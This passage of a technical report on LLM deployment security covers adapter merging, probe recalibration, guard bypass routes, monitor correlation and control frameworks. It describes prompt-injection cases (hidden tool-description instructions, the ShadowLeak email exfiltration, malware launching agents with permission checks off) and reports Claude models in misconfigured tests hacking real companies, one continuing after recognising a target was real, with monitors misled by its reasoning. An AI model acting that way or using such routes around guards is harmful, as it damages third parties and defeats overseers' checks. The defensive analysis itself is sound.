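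Merging probably didn't cause this weakness in Qwen, because the unmerged model's compliance also doubled under the first attack, from 24% to 48%. But an operator who tested the merged models only with plainly worded requests would have rated the Qwen and Llama versions about equally safe.

Merging can also reverse safety losses from fine-tuning, according to work by Bhardwaj and colleagues cited in the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026). The survey warns that a merged model's safety may vary with its level of capability, so an average safety score may hide weaknesses.

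### When one update drowns out another

Two safety controls can also interfere with each other. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of Gemma 3 1B to rate how harmful medical prompts are on a four-level scale, and another copy to refuse adversarial prompts. They then merged the two with equal weights. These were full fine-tunes of a very small model, not adapters, but the merging formula is the same. The table gives some of their results, in per cent.

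| Version | Harm level rated correctly | Adversarial prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Trained to rate harm | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Merged by simple averaging | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| Merged with DARE and TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |

The merged models kept most of the refusals but lost almost all of the ability to rate harm, so testing only refusals would have made the merge look successful.

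The two updates were almost at right angles (cosine similarity 0.011), so they did not push the weights in opposite directions. Choudhary and colleagues attribute the loss of harm rating to the difference in the updates' size. The refusal update was four to five times larger in every layer, partly because it came from about 29 times as much training data. When they retrained the refusal model on an equal amount of data, the models merged with three of the four methods still lost the ability to rate harm. The model merged with the fourth method, which combines DARE and TIES, recovered 20% of that ability but refused only 29.2% of adversarial prompts. Size therefore seems to matter, but the retrained refusal model was also weaker at refusing on its own, so the two causes are hard to separate.

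Public adapters vary in size at least as much. If an operator merges a small safety adapter with a large maths adapter, the safety adapter may have little effect on the result.

Compressing the merged update can make this worse. Four rank-16 adapters add up to an update with a rank of up to 64, and an operator who wants a normal adapter file may cut the rank back to 16 by keeping only the strongest directions. He, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Compress then Merge*, found that this step tends to favour adapters with large updates, while those with small updates lose disproportionately more accuracy. They didn't measure safety, but a safety adapter with a small update could plausibly lose effectiveness in the same way, and a test run before compression wouldn't detect the loss.

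### Refusal adapters that refuse everything

Merging can also make a model refuse far too often. *LOCKET* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) describes a system for selling a model's skills separately. Each skill has an adapter trained to make the model refuse requests that need that skill. If a customer has paid for summaries but not for maths or database queries, the server merges the maths and database adapters and applies them to the base model.

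With existing merging methods, the model answered every prompt with "Sorry, sorry, …", including prompts for skills the customer had paid for. Each adapter made the model more likely to refuse, and their combined effect was much too strong.

LOCKET limits the merged update's spectral norm, which is its largest singular value and measures the most it can stretch any input. For each layer, the system calculates a cap c from the strongest single adapter:

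c = τ · max( ‖ΔW₁‖₂, ‖ΔW₂‖₂, …, ‖ΔWₙ‖₂ )

If the merged update's norm is above the cap c, the system multiplies the whole update by c/‖ΔW‖₂. Suppose two adapters have norms of 3 and 2 and point in the same direction, so their sum has a norm of 5. With τ at 0.8, the cap is 2.4, and the system scales the merged update to 48% of its size. This prevents the merged adapter from being stronger in any layer than the strongest single adapter.

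He, Duddu and Asokan compared merging with this cap to eight other merging methods on DeepSeek-7B-Math, locking three skills and leaving a fourth available. Seven of the eight made the model refuse nearly everything, and the other failed to lock the three skills properly. With the cap, the model scored zero on the locked skills and did at least as well as the original model on the available one.

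The right value of τ depended on which adapters they merged. For this model they tuned it to values from 0.5 to 0.9 using 100 examples from each test set, which probably makes the results look slightly better than they would on new data. An operator would have to tune and test the cap again for each combination. Performance also declined as the number of adapters grew. With seven of eight skills locked, the model still answered up to 11% of questions on some locked subjects correctly, and its accuracy on philosophy, the only unlocked subject, fell from 49% to 34%.

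These adapters lock paid features, but He, Duddu and Asokan suggest that the same approach could lock dangerous ones. The cap seems well suited to refusal adapters that reinforce each other. It offers less protection against lost refusals, because it limits the size of the merged update but not its direction. An adapter that can suppress refusals by itself would keep much of its strength under a cap based on the strongest adapter.

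### A million combinations

Among the 47 serving systems in Kliukovkin's review that report the number of adapters in their main experiment, the median is 20. An operator with 20 adapters can form 190 pairs, 1,140 triples, and 1,048,575 (2²⁰ − 1) combinations of any size, counting single adapters.

If a refusal test took ten minutes, testing all 190 pairs would take about 32 hours, and testing every combination would take about 20 years. If each adapter could be applied at five strengths (values of λ), those pairs would become 4,750 models.

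Testing every pair of adapters would not show whether larger groups are safe. In the toy example, three adapters each subtract 0.2 from a margin of 0.5. Any two leave a margin of 0.1, so every pair is safe, but all three together lower it to -0.1, which is unsafe.

The practical approach is to allow only approved combinations and test the exact merged model for each one. Few products need more than a handful. If the company with the database assistant added a second adapter for its house style, it would need to test "sql-lora" alone, the style adapter alone, and the two together. The serving software should reject anything else, including an approved combination at a strength other than the one tested.

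"Exact" means the same base version, adapter files, values of λ and merging method, followed by any compression the operator plans to use. If the operator saves the merged weights, a hash of the file can tie the test result to the model in use. If the software merges adapters while it runs, there may be no saved file, and the operator has to record the components and settings instead.

The test should include harmful requests in plain and disguised wording, along with harmless ones, since a merge can fail by refusing too little or too much. When someone retrains an adapter, every approved combination that contains it needs a new test, which is manageable with three versions but would be impractical with a million.

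### Checking adapters before a merge

Some adapters are unsuitable for merging for simpler reasons. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, propose two quick checks for adapters from public libraries. The first compares the base model named in the adapter's configuration file with the one the operator plans to use, and requires an exact match. The second calculates the total size of the adapter's update across all layers:

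N = √( ‖ΔW₁‖² + ‖ΔW₂‖² + … )

Each subscript identifies one of an adapter's adapted matrices, and ‖ΔW‖² is the sum of the squared entries of ΔW. An adapter fails if N is 1.0 or less, because an update that small may have almost no effect.

The checks rejected two of six candidate adapters for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. One, offered as a coding adapter, had a total size of 0.02 and barely changed the model's behaviour. The other was described on its public page as an adapter for Llama 3.1, but its configuration file listed Llama 3. For Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3, the checks rejected two of four candidates, both made for earlier versions.

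The adapter for the wrong base model sharply reduced accuracy. The Llama model answered 70.7% of a set of school maths problems correctly before merging and 61.5% after a plain merge of four approved adapters. Adding the wrong-base adapter cut the score to 38.1%, while adding the near-empty one changed it by only 0.3 points. The original selection of four, which included both faulty adapters, scored 12.4 points lower than the approved four, and the wrong-base adapter accounted for nearly all of the difference.

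Aharon and colleagues also sampled 80 adapters from search results for the Llama and Mistral models, and only six passed. Some of the other 74 would not load, but many were probably fine with the version of the model their makers had used. Still, someone who picked an adapter by its search listing would often have merged it into the wrong base.

A short behavioural test would not replace the version check. When Aharon and colleagues compared the model's output with and without each adapter on ten short prompts, the adapter for the wrong base model looked normal because Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 are so similar.

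The two checks establish which base model an adapter belongs to and whether it does anything, but not whether it is safe. Aharon and colleagues acknowledge that an adapter with a backdoor could pass both. The version check also relies on an accurate configuration file, and the size check has no upper limit. The paper's benchmarks covered maths and programming but did not measure refusals. An operator should still run both checks first, since they take little effort and a mismatched adapter would make any later safety test hard to interpret. The operator should then scan the separate files for backdoors before merging them.

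### Many adapters on one base

An operator can offer many skills without merging adapters, because engines such as vLLM and SGLang can apply a different adapter to each request, as in the database example. All requests use the same base weights, so the engine can run a batch of them through those weights together and then add each request's adapter output. Active adapters stay in GPU memory. When that memory is full, the engine typically removes the least recently used adapter and reloads it when a request needs it.

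Loading 20 adapters this way is very different from merging them. If every request uses one adapter at a fixed strength, the adapters share memory, but their corrections are never added together in the same reply. The operator therefore has 21 versions to test, including the base model alone.

That separation depends on the software and its settings. According to Kliukovkin, the open-source engine llama.cpp lets each request select an adapter and its scale, so a caller could run an approved adapter at an untested strength. DyMerge-LoRA, a research system in the same review, combines several adapters at runtime for a single request. A list of approved adapter files would not prevent untested scales or combinations, so the operator also has to restrict which ones a request can use.

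Some faster serving methods also change the model's output slightly. Kliukovkin classed 25 of the 62 systems in the review as approximate, usually with a small reported loss in quality. An operator who adopts one should repeat the refusal tests on it, because the results may differ from those on an exact engine.

None of the 62 systems in Kliukovkin's review addresses how an operator should decide whether to admit an untrusted adapter. Only one treats trust as a design goal, and it aims to protect the privacy of the model's internal values. Kliukovkin found that research on backdoored adapters has not been connected to research on serving adapters. The review covers papers about speed and capacity, and it left out seven that Kliukovkin identified but could not read in full, so it shows a gap in the research but doesn't prove that no operator screens adapters.

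The gap matters because a few adapters reach a large share of users. In Kliukovkin's census, 1% of the public adapters received 30% of the downloads over the previous 30 days. A harmful adapter among them could spread widely, but a library could start by screening only these adapters, about 70 files, and cover nearly a third of its downloads.

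## Failures between components on the request path

Every control on a request's path can pass its own test and still fail once an operator connects it to the others. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys 128 papers on AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks, and argues that defences for individual components cannot secure such systems on their own.

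An operator who relies on a guard usually assumes that the guard and the model process the same text, that the guard's calibration fits the weights in use, that every request passes through the guard, and that at least one component has access to the whole task. Each of these assumptions can be false even when every component is working.

### Text that the guard never receives

A guard at the gateway usually gets only the user's message. The model also gets the system prompt, and an agent's software may add retrieved documents, stored memories and descriptions of the available tools. If one of these additions contains a harmful instruction, the guard may approve the request without having checked that instruction. A guard with a shorter input limit than the model may also cut off the end of a long prompt and miss harmful text there.

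Human reviewers can miss instructions to the model hidden in a tool's description. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) cites a demonstration of such hidden instructions by Invariant Labs. Users often see only part of a tool's description, and a supplier can change it after the operator has approved the tool. Matsuoka recommends that operators sign each description, approve it again after any change and show reviewers everything the model receives.

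A text guard needs the finished prompt for the same reason. The operator should run the guard after the software has added everything to the prompt, check later additions as they arrive, and reject or split any prompt that is longer than the guard's limit. This takes more computation and may cause false alarms if the system prompt mentions prohibited subjects, so the operator has to set the guard's threshold using finished prompts too.

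### A probe calibrated on other weights

A text guard can protect any model, but an activation probe has to be used with the weights it was trained on. The probe's threshold T, which the operator might set so that the probe flags 1% of harmless prompts, also has to match those weights.

Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The share that the probe flags is:

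false-positive rate = 1 − Φ( (T − μ) / σ )

Here Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. With μ at 0, σ at 1 and T at 2.33, the probe flags 1% of harmless prompts. If an update adds 1.3 to every score, the probe flags 15% of them. Harmful prompts also score 1.3 higher, so the probe ranks them above harmless ones just as well as before, and its AUC, which measures only ranking, does not change.

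Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured a shift of about this size. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts, froze each probe and its threshold, and applied them to a later public version of the same model. When the instruction-trained version of Mistral 7B v0.1 replaced the pretrained-only version, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, or from about 10,000 to 151,000 false alarms per million harmless requests. The share of harmful prompts detected also rose, from 39.6% to 79.1%, while AUC fell by less than 0.006.

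The shift can also go the other way. Between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of Mistral 7B Instruct, detection fell from 73.8% to 36.5% and false alarms fell to about a twentieth of their earlier rate. AUC barely changed, from 0.978 to 0.973. An operator who tracked only the number of alarms could have mistaken this for an improvement.

Shire and Kim made 18 such comparisons, covering 16 updates. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten, fell by at least half in one and changed less in the other seven. Most of the large changes came from updates that turned a pretrained-only model into an assistant. The rest came from updates between assistant versions or between stages of post-training. But Shire and Kim also formatted the prompts differently in the two groups, so they can't attribute the difference to the kind of update.

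Even a minor version update can raise the false-positive rate. The rate roughly tripled between the base versions of Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, although AUC stayed at 0.916 and a standard measure of similarity between the two models' activations stayed at or above 0.99 out of 1.

### Adapters, merges and lower precision

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested changes that operators commonly make to a model they already run. It used two instruction-trained models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, with probes for four tasks at six depths in the network. Some of the changes were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory. In the table, a large drop means a fall in AUC of at least 0.05.

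| Change to the model | Median change in AUC | Cases with a large drop (%) | Cases with AUC below 0.70 afterwards (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, three types | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9 | 0 |
| LoRA adapter, loaded separately | −0.037 | 43.3 | 13.8 |
| LoRA adapter, merged into the base | −0.038 | 43.2 | 13.8 |
| LoRA adapter trained on a 4-bit base | −0.057 | 53.8 | 13.8 |

Lower precision alone did little harm to ranking, but adapters often did a lot. Merging made no difference, as expected, because merged and separate adapters apply the same correction. Duan merged one adapter at a time, so the result doesn't cover combinations of several.

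Large drops were also more common for some tasks than others. Across all the updates, they occurred in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal information, 36% for probes that detect harmful requests and 8% for probes that distinguish requests a model should refuse from harmless ones that resemble them.

A threshold set before quantization may not work as well afterward, even though quantization has little effect on AUC. Shire and Kim cite a study of a different kind of compression, in which setting two of every four weights to zero lowered the share of prompts a probe flagged at a fixed threshold. In their own hardware test, by contrast, moving identical weights to another type of graphics processor changed the false-positive rate by less than 0.3% of its value.

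Adapters meant to improve safety can disturb a probe more than ordinary adapters can. Shire and Kim trained adapters for Mistral 7B v0.1 and measured the probe's false-positive rate at many depths. After 25 steps of training on a public safety dataset, the rate at the worst-affected depth was 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times after the same amount of training on general instructions. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that refusal training lowered the AUC of ordinary probes by roughly 8 to 10 points (on a scale of 100) on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The better version of a probe based on an input's angular distance from reference examples lost less than 5 points on average.

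Other results are more favourable to reusing probes. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four pretrained-only models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied each probe unchanged to a chat version of the same model and to a version trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model. AUC changed by between −0.015 and +0.053 over two sets of prompts.

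This happened even though the direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°. A 30° rotation alone would leave 87% (cos 30°) of the separation along the old direction, which is often enough to keep the ranking. Tsatsos measured ranking and did not set thresholds for a target false-positive rate, so these results don't conflict with the threshold shifts that Shire and Kim found.

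They are harder to reconcile with Duan's large drops. The choice of layer probably explains part of the difference. Duan averaged over six fixed depths, while Tsatsos, like Shire and Kim, picked the depth where each probe worked best on the original model. Away from that depth, Shire and Kim also saw AUC fall by as much as 0.106. Few such measurements exist so far, and those described here come from open models far smaller than the leading hosted ones.

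### Recalibrating the probe

The simplest check after an update is to run a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model and count how many the probe flags. In Shire and Kim's tests at many depths, this count identified 94% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved, compared with 2% for a rule based on AUC. The count also correctly cleared 89% of the remaining cases.

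If the false-positive rate has changed, the operator can use the same prompts to choose a new threshold, without labelling any new ones. This brought the average rate to within 2% of its target in all nine cases that Shire and Kim tried. However, the probe may still catch fewer harmful prompts than before. After the update that had caused 15.12% false positives, it caught 35.1% of them with the new threshold, compared with 39.6% on the original model.

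A new threshold can't repair a damaged ranking, so Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fitted a matrix that converts the new activations into approximations of the old ones. Duan then applied the frozen probe to the converted activations. This repaired all 111 damaged cases in the test, where a repair meant recovering half the lost AUC or returning it to above 0.70.

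Shire and Kim tried two forms of this conversion and found that it preserved ranking but often left the false-positive rate wrong. The rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with one form and in 13 of 27 with the other. Operators who use this repair should therefore reset the threshold afterwards. Retraining the probe on labelled examples takes more work, but it recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC in Duan's experiments.

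A probe needs particular care if developers have used its score to train the model. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes how a frozen probe's score can then fall while the unwanted behaviour persists. As a remedy, it tests repeatedly refitting the probe as the model changes.

The company with the database assistant would need two thresholds at once, one for the base model alone and one for the model with "sql-lora" loaded. The software can use the request's "model" field to select the right one.

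### Routes around the guard

A guard can check only the requests that reach it. A company might run its guard at the gateway but leave the serving engine's own address open for testing. A nightly batch job might call the engine directly, or a request that times out might go to a backup server with no filters. Anyone using such a route gets replies from a model protected only by its refusal training. The gateway has no record of the exchange, and tests sent through the main route would miss the problem.

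Matsuoka describes a case in which attackers used tools that were already installed. In August 2025, malware in Nx, a package for software developers, looked for coding agents on infected computers and tried to start them with their permission checks off, so that they would help find sensitive files. The attack depended on how the agents were started, and nobody had tampered with their models.

The remedy is to send all traffic through one boundary enforced outside the model. Matsuoka's version covers every tool name, connector, background process, retry and configuration change. For the database assistant, the network should allow only the gateway to connect to the serving engine, and the engine should reject any request without the gateway's credentials. A written policy requiring staff to use the gateway would leave the other routes open.

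Such a boundary also works only if it is enabled. Matsuoka cites a study of messages that spread from one agent to another. In that study, isolating the agents from the rest of the computer stopped the full chain of infection, but none of the 82 public configurations that the researchers could analyse had this isolation enabled.

### Harmless steps in a harmful task

A sequence of actions can cause harm even when each component does something it is allowed to do. ShadowLeak, a vulnerability that OpenAI fixed in August 2025, affected ChatGPT's research agent when it was connected to a user's Gmail. An email with hidden text could lead the agent to collect private information from the inbox and send it to an outside address. Reading an email, searching an inbox and opening a web page are normal tasks for this agent, so a check on any one of them might pass.

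The attack's discoverers reported that it succeeded every time in repeated tests, though Matsuoka found no confirmed victims. The service's own computers made the outgoing request, so monitoring on the user's computer or company network could miss it.

A person can also split a harmful project across several requests, accounts or models. A guard that judges one exchange at a time then lacks the information to recognize the harm, however accurate it is.

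Matsuoka recommends limiting what the combined steps can do, which works even if no component detects the task. In particular, no single run of an agent should have both unrestricted access to confidential data and an unrestricted way to send data out. This restricts users, because many useful jobs need both, such as summarising a contract and emailing the summary to a client. In these cases, the operator can require approval for the final step.

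### Models told that the internet was a simulation

A control can also depend on a description of its surroundings. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which this description was false. They occurred during hacking tests in which Claude models had to find secret information on a fictional network. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an environment built by the outside testing company Irregular had left the connection open.

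Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers the first three incidents the company found, in a review of 141,006 test runs. The fourth was found in August, in records the first review had missed.

| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems | Kept stating in its reasoning that it was in a simulation |
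| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Broke into a real company that shared its name with the fictional target | Recognised that the company was real, and continued |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application | Decided at first that the internet was a replica, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it had tried and failed to abandon an impossible task | Treated the systems as part of the exercise |

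The models ran without their usual cyber classifiers so that the tests could measure their full abilities. Anthropic acknowledges that this is safe only inside a properly contained environment. The mistaken belief that the environment was sealed misled the models, and because it was not sealed, running them without classifiers was not justified.

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model). It revised that view in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, concluding that the models had also behaved badly. They interpreted evidence in a biased way that justified continuing, and they recklessly pursued the task even when it could cause harm. Anthropic also says it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on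 their written reasoning alone.

It reached this judgement partly by replaying the incidents with altered evidence. Making the environment look more real did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did, although the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm. Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 responded more to whether it had permission. It engaged the real system in about 67% of replays that included a public record of the domain's registration, about 23% of those with a banner marking a production system, and none of those with a note from the system's operator.

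The false prompt only partly explains the four incidents. A correct prompt or a closed connection might have prevented all of them, but a more careful model would have stopped when the evidence contradicted its instructions. Newer models do better but are still unreliable. In 150 simulated runs of a similar exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82%, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

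Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case, reported by UK AISI, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. UK AISI had given the model internet access on purpose, so this case did not come from the same misconfiguration.

### What two imperfect controls miss together

Anthropic also checked which of its monitors would have caught the incidents. One monitor, which uses Claude Opus 4.8 to review records of a model's actions after the fact, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it received the model's reasoning and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning. The reasoning repeatedly described the environment as simulated, and the monitor also treated it that way. Another monitor, a classifier that approves or blocks an agent's actions in Anthropic's coding tool, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only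 7% of the internal research model's, perhaps because its instructions allowed intended hacking exercises.

These results matter for any defence made of several layers. Suppose two controls miss shares m₁ and m₂ of attacks, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. The share that gets past both is:

joint miss rate = m₁m₂ + ρ · √( m₁(1 − m₁) · m₂(1 − m₂) )

If two controls each miss 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, the correlation ρ is 0 and the joint miss rate is 1%. If ρ is 0.5, the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. Out of 1,000 attacks, 100 get past one control in either case. The other control stops 90 of those if the errors are independent, but only 45 if ρ is 0.5 and none if ρ is 1.

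A second control can add nothing even when the correlation ρ between the two controls' misses looks modest. If one control misses 10% of attacks and the other 1%, ρ cannot exceed about 0.3. At that value, every attack that gets past the better control also gets past the weaker one, so the joint miss rate is 1%, the same as for the better control alone.

Errors can be correlated even when neither control influences the other, because some attacks are harder to detect than others. Suppose a tenth of attacks are well disguised. Each control misses 73% of these and 3% of the rest, and within each group their errors are independent. Each control misses 10% of attacks overall, but both miss the same 5.4%, almost the same as with a correlation of 0.5. An attacker who learned to use only well-disguised attacks would get past both controls 53% of the time.

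Controls also fail together when they share a component. Refusal training and an activation probe both depend on the model's weights, so a single adapter could weaken the refusals and shift the activations that the probe measures. That adapter would not affect a text guard with its own weights and different training data, though the guard might miss the same disguised requests as the model.

There is little evidence on how strongly the errors of real controls are correlated. Cunningham and colleagues measured score correlations that support combining a probe with a guard classifier, but these don't give the correlation between misses at a particular threshold. Anthropic's monitoring result shows that errors can become linked when reasoning misleads both the model and its monitor, but it doesn't give a value for ρ.

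An operator can measure the joint miss rate directly by sending the same attacks to both controls and having each record its verdict without blocking. If each control misses about 100 of 1,000 attacks, both should miss about 10 of the same attacks if their misses are independent, and about 55 if their misses have a correlation of 0.5. A test of moderate size can therefore distinguish the two cases. The result applies only to the kinds of attack tested.

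### A signed record of the whole stack

Many of these failures start when someone changes one component without checking the others. Matsuoka's first recommendation is to attest the complete deployed system, which means recording what it contains and verifying that the running system matches the record. The record covers the base model, adapters, tokenizer, prompt templates, surrounding software, plugins, tool descriptions, policies and any approved store of memories, each with a hash or signed version. Any change counts as a new release that needs a security review.

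The results on probes suggest adding to that list the numerical precision of the weights, the version of each guard, and the probe's weights, layer and threshold. At start-up, the database assistant's server could compare the files it has loaded with the signed record and refuse to run if they differ. Anyone who replaced "sql-lora" with a newer version would then have to recalibrate the probe before the service could start.

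A signature shows that someone approved a set of files, but not that the files are safe. A hash can't show whether a machine is connected to the internet. Operators of test environments therefore need to block outside connections at the network level and verify the block independently. Matsuoka also recommends fake credentials, monitoring from outside the environment and an automatic stop if the model contacts an unexpected address.

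### Keeping the model away from the controls on its actions

Matsuoka also recommends separating inference, the generation of text, from the execution of any action the text proposes. The model runs without network credentials. A separate program, called a tool broker, checks each proposed action against fixed rules about permitted operations, destinations and amounts. For the database assistant, the model would write the query and the broker would run it through an account that can read but not change the sales tables. A malicious adapter could still produce a command to delete records, but the database would reject it.

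This approach doesn't depend on judging whether the model is trustworthy or whether a simulation is real. However, somebody has to write the rules, and strict rules block some legitimate work. Matsuoka cites CaMeL, a system that separates trusted instructions from untrusted data. CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in a standard test of agents while maintaining its security guarantee.

The operating system can enforce similar limits on agents that run on a developer's own computer. In *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering*, Gore (2026) built a coding agent with a sandbox that restricts access to files and the network. Once the sandbox is on, the agent cannot lift the restrictions during that session, and any program it starts inherits them, neither of which is true of a restriction written into the agent's prompt.

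### Testing the assembled system

Gore tested the complete agent with 23 deliberately simple checks, and it did as well as the best commercial agent fitted with similar controls. The checks show that each control works when installed with the others, but not how well it would withstand a skilled attacker. Gore also found that the same model could produce inconsistent security results, which is a good reason to repeat each check.

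Matsuoka proposes that tests of an assembled system separately record whether the agent recognised an attack, whether it refused, whether an external control blocked the action and whether the system recovered without loss. If the model or the text it receives is compromised, only the external block and the recovery remain reliable. If a test reports only a single success rate, a lucky refusal could be mistaken for proof that the broker works.

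For the database assistant, the test would include a harmful request sent through the gateway, another sent straight to the serving engine, and a third hidden in a document that the software adds to the prompt. The second should fail to connect, whatever the model would have replied. The platform team would run all three with and without "sql-lora", then temporarily make the model propose a forbidden deletion to confirm that the database account rejects it.

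## Assigning, testing and updating the controls

Each test of the assembled system needs an owner, who repeats it when a component changes. Several organisations publish frameworks that help an operator divide up this work. These frameworks cover ownership and change control in more detail than adapters and merged models, so an operator that uses adapters or merged models will probably have to add its own entries for them.

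### What the published frameworks offer

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls for information systems. An overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is the home page of NIST's project to write overlays for AI. NIST renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS on October 20, 2026, to comply with an executive order that has federal agencies write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

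NIST plans overlays for five uses, including language-model assistants, but its project page so far offers only a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline from January 2026. In the outline, NIST (2026) planned to release two volumes for comment by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (April to June) and to finish the series in 2027 if resources allow. NIST updated the project page in October but did not announce either volume there.

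The outline deals with predictive AI, such as a model that forecasts machine failures, so it doesn't apply directly to language models, but some of its advice would still suit them. NIST warns that "minor configuration changes could significantly alter model behavior" and suggests scanning for vulnerabilities at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its pipeline, and at regular intervals. It doesn't define "significant", so an operator has to decide whether adding a small adapter file qualifies. It should qualify, because a small adapter can have a large effect on refusals.

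The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) accompany the AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of controls in 18 domains. The guidelines call for an independent assessment at least once a year and after significant changes. They also call for providers to keep evidence that links model versions, training data and deployed systems. The definition of a model provider covers organisations that develop, train and distribute fine-tuned models. A company that trains an adapter only for its own staff doesn't clearly fit, because it doesn't distribute the adapter.

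The Center for Internet Security (CIS) adapts its general security controls to AI in its language-model guide. CIS wants companies to treat models like other software, with fixed versions, a registry, integrity checks and a retirement policy. Astrix Security, a security vendor, describes itself as the guide's principal author. A companion workbook from CIS (2026) is the closest of these publications to a control map. Teams can use this spreadsheet to match controls to assets, agree on owners and track implementation. A control map also needs test results, because a team can implement a control that doesn't work.

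Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) sorts controls by who can implement them. Google's *Controls* assigns the cleaning of training data to model creators, access management to model consumers, and the filtering of prompts and replies to both. Consumers that store models themselves also need an inventory and integrity checks. A company that fine-tunes a model may wrongly class itself as only a consumer. The company with the database assistant consumes Llama 3.2 3B Instruct but creates "sql-lora", so it needs the training-data controls as well.

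| Framework | Status in December 2026 | Adapters and merged models |
|---|---|---|
| NIST overlays (COSIS) | Concept paper and annotated outline; no full draft | The outline covers fine-tuning of predictive AI but names neither |
| AI Controls Matrix 1.1 guidelines for model providers | Final, June 2026 | Fine-tuned models are in scope; the audit controls name neither |
| CIS guide and workbook | Final, April and July 2026 | CIS's descriptions mention fine-tuning but name neither |
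| Google SAIF controls | Live web page, undated | The controls name neither, and don't mention fine-tuning |

### A full map for the database assistant

Suppose the company adds a second adapter, "style-lora", which a contractor trained to write in the house style. Some staff want queries and explanations in that style, so the model team merges the two adapters into a third file, "sql-style". One vLLM server now offers four versions of the model: the base alone, the base with either adapter, and the base with the merged file. All traffic enters through a gateway, and a guard classifier checks every finished prompt and reply.

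| Component | Control | Owner | Test | Evidence kept | Known gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | Refusal training | Model team | Send harmful and harmless requests with the guard off | Replies, grader version, hash of the weights | Refuses very few jailbreak prompts |
| "sql-lora" | Refusal test before release | Data team trains; model team approves | Compare replies with and without the adapter | Both sets of replies, training data, file hash | Refusals may have weakened on subjects outside the test |
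| "style-lora" | Checks on files from outside | Model team | Check the base version and update size, scan for backdoors, then test refusals | Scan scores, contractor's name, replies, file hash | The company has not seen the training data |
| "sql-style" | Approval of one exact merge | Model team | Test refusals and both skills on the merged file | Merge settings, replies, file hash | Approval covers no other strength or method |
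| vLLM server | Fixed adapter list; connections from the gateway only | Platform team | Request an unlisted adapter; call the server directly | Log of both rejections | The list doesn't show whether an approved adapter is safe |
| Guard classifier | Blocks harmful prompts and replies | Security team | Run labelled exchanges in each language staff use; stop the guard during a request | Scores, labels, threshold, guard version | Misses some disguised requests |
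| Gateway | Keys, rate limits and model permissions | Identity team | Try a revoked key, too many requests and an account without permission | Gateway log and settings | A thief with a valid key gets through |
| Whole request path | Signed record of versions | Service manager | Send harmful and harmless requests through every route | Result from each component, signed record | Finds only failures that the test requests trigger |

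The gaps show how much the rows depend on one another. In Li and colleagues' test, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct refused only 2% of jailbreak prompts, so the service relies on the guard to stop the rest. The company should consider this when deciding whether to keep the service running if the guard crashes.

The data team trains "sql-lora" but doesn't approve it, because the team has a deadline and the adapter's main purpose is to write good queries. The Cloud Security Alliance similarly recommends that assessors be independent of the teams that build and run the system. The software should be separated too. NIST suggests giving training pipelines and inference services separate identities, each with access only to the data and files it needs. A training job then couldn't write to the folder from which vLLM loads approved adapters.

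Two rows cover controls that the company didn't create. Meta trained Llama's refusals, and the contractor trained "style-lora", but neither knows when the company changes its server. The model team owns both rows because it can test the files and stop using them.

The company should keep the full replies as well as the refusal rates. Graders make mistakes, and stored replies let the model team regrade old and new versions with a better grader. Once the replies are discarded, their refusal rate is hard to compare with others. The replies may contain dangerous instructions or personal data, so they need restricted access and a deletion date.

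### Testing for mistaken refusals

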